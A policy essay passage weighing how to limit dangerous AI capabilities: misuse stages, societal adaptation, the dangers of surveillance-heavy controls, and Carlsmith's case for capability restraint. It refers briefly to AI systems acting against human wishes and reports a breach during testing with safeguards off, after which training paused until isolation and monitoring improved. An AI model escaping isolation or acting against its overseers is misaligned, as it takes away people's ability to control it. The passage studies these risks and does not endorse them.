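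They also doubt that training a model to refuse harmful requests can be the main defence, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. An email written to trick an employee can look like ordinary marketing. Email filters and secure software can better stop the attack, and they work no matter which model the attacker used.

The June order supports part of this argument. The government withdrew Fable from all users even though other models, including a Chinese one, had the capability that had caused the alarm. Withdrawing one model prevents little harm if attackers can switch to another, but a defence that halves the success rate of attacks halves the harm whichever model attackers use.

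Anderljung and Hazell agree with much of this. They divide misuse into three stages: someone gets the capability, the misuse causes harm, and other people respond. They say measures at the later stages are usually better targeted because more facts are available by then. A company can't tell whether someone who asks how to hack a network is a thief or a security consultant, but the police can after a theft. For AI-written phishing, they think better filters on incoming mail may be the most effective measure.

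But they make an exception where the later stages are weak. A chemical attack could happen almost anywhere, and punishing the attacker doesn't undo the deaths. Resilience is a good answer to harms that society can absorb and learn from, such as fraud, but a poorer one to harms that kill thousands before anyone can respond, unless someone has already built the defence.

Restricting access can also help defenders prepare. The organisations that got Mythos Preview in April were defenders, who were meant to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to restrictions is therefore stronger when nobody uses the restriction to prepare for wider access.

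### Adapting as capabilities spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi, Anderljung and others, defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, given how far it has already spread. Society can avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy the damage afterwards. Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling which capabilities exist and who has them gets harder as more developers can build advanced systems, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. But they intend adaptation to complement restrictions, not replace them.

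Suppose a new hacking capability, once public, would cause 100 units of harm a month until software companies had repaired the flaws it exploits, which takes them a year. If the developer releases it to the public immediately, it causes 1,200 units of harm. If the developer gives it only to defenders, and other companies' models catch up after nine months, the public has it for only three months before the repairs are finished, and the harm falls to 300 units.

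Those savings depend on the defenders starting work straight away. If they wait until the capability spreads, it will still cause 1,200 units of harm, but nine months later. A government that restricts a model should therefore also ask who will use the delay, and for what.

Adaptation can be too slow. Software companies can patch millions of computers overnight, but there is no equally fast way to protect people's lungs. If a capability will spread in nine months and a defence against it takes ten years, restricting one model achieves very little, and the choice is between much wider controls and accepting the risk.

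### When the controls are dangerous

Wider controls can create grave risks of their own. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how to protect civilisation if some technology made mass destruction easy for individuals. His answer included stronger global government and extremely effective preventive policing, which might mean watching nearly everyone all the time. He acknowledged that despots could abuse such powers. The economist Bryan Caplan had already warned in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government could turn totalitarian and last, because it would have no free neighbours to compete with it.

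Nothing that happened to Fable or Sol came near this, but the restrictions gave some people more power over others. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" who could use the newest model, with no law, process or oversight. An official who decides which businesses get the best AI can use that power to reward friends and punish critics. Monitoring had a drawback too. To help catch attackers, Anthropic required everything customers sent to Fable to be stored for 30 days, even for businesses that had previously been able to insist on no storage. It later let eligible businesses use the model without storage while it developed a system that keeps the data under the customer's control.

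One reply is that these dangers depend on how a government controls AI. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Letting courts overturn decisions, publishing the reasons for them and setting an expiry date would all make abuse less likely. These safeguards would also slow the government down, which is a drawback when a dangerous model is already in public use.

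Another reply is that choosing between two disasters depends on how likely each one is, not just how severe. The risk of tyranny seems tiny for a filter on requests about viruses or a 13-day delay, and much larger for a permanent world agency that inspects every computer. So this objection is a good reason to keep restrictions narrow and temporary, but not to reject them all.

### Carlsmith's case for restraint

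The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more concerned about AI systems acting against human wishes than about people misusing them. In *Paths and Waystations in AI Safety* (2025), he names three things that help keep AI development safe: progress in making systems safe, the ability to measure how dangerous they are, and capability restraint, which means being able to hold back AI development when safety requires it. Developers who know they can't make a more powerful system safe need to be able to stop developing it.

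Filters and vetted access don't address this concern, because a model can do harm before anyone releases it. Fried reports that OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards for testing when a breach occurred involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training, including work on Astra, until it had strengthened its isolation and monitoring. The pause was restraint in Carlsmith's sense, though brief and voluntary. Anderljung and Hazell's equation wouldn't count the breach unless somebody intended it, so a regulator who relied on the equation alone would undervalue restraint.

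Restricting a capability is also easier to justify when society is least able to rely on resilience instead. A society learns to withstand fraud by suffering some of it, but it couldn't learn from a disaster that left nobody able to respond.

Holding back a model's development blocks every use of it, good and bad. Suppose that going ahead now carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that six months of safety work would halve that chance. The delay would save 400,000 lives on average. If the new model would have led to treatments that saved 50,000 lives in those six months, waiting is clearly right. But if the original chance is 1 in a million, the delay saves only 4,000 lives on average, far fewer than the 50,000 the treatments would have saved.

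Both calculations also depend on the whole industry waiting. If one company stops for six months and its competitors don't, the chance of disaster may barely fall, while that company loses its influence over them. Carlsmith's argument therefore supports developing a way for companies to stop together before knowing whether they'll need to. Preparing would be much less of a burden than pausing, so it could be worthwhile even if the chance of disaster were nearer 1 in a million.
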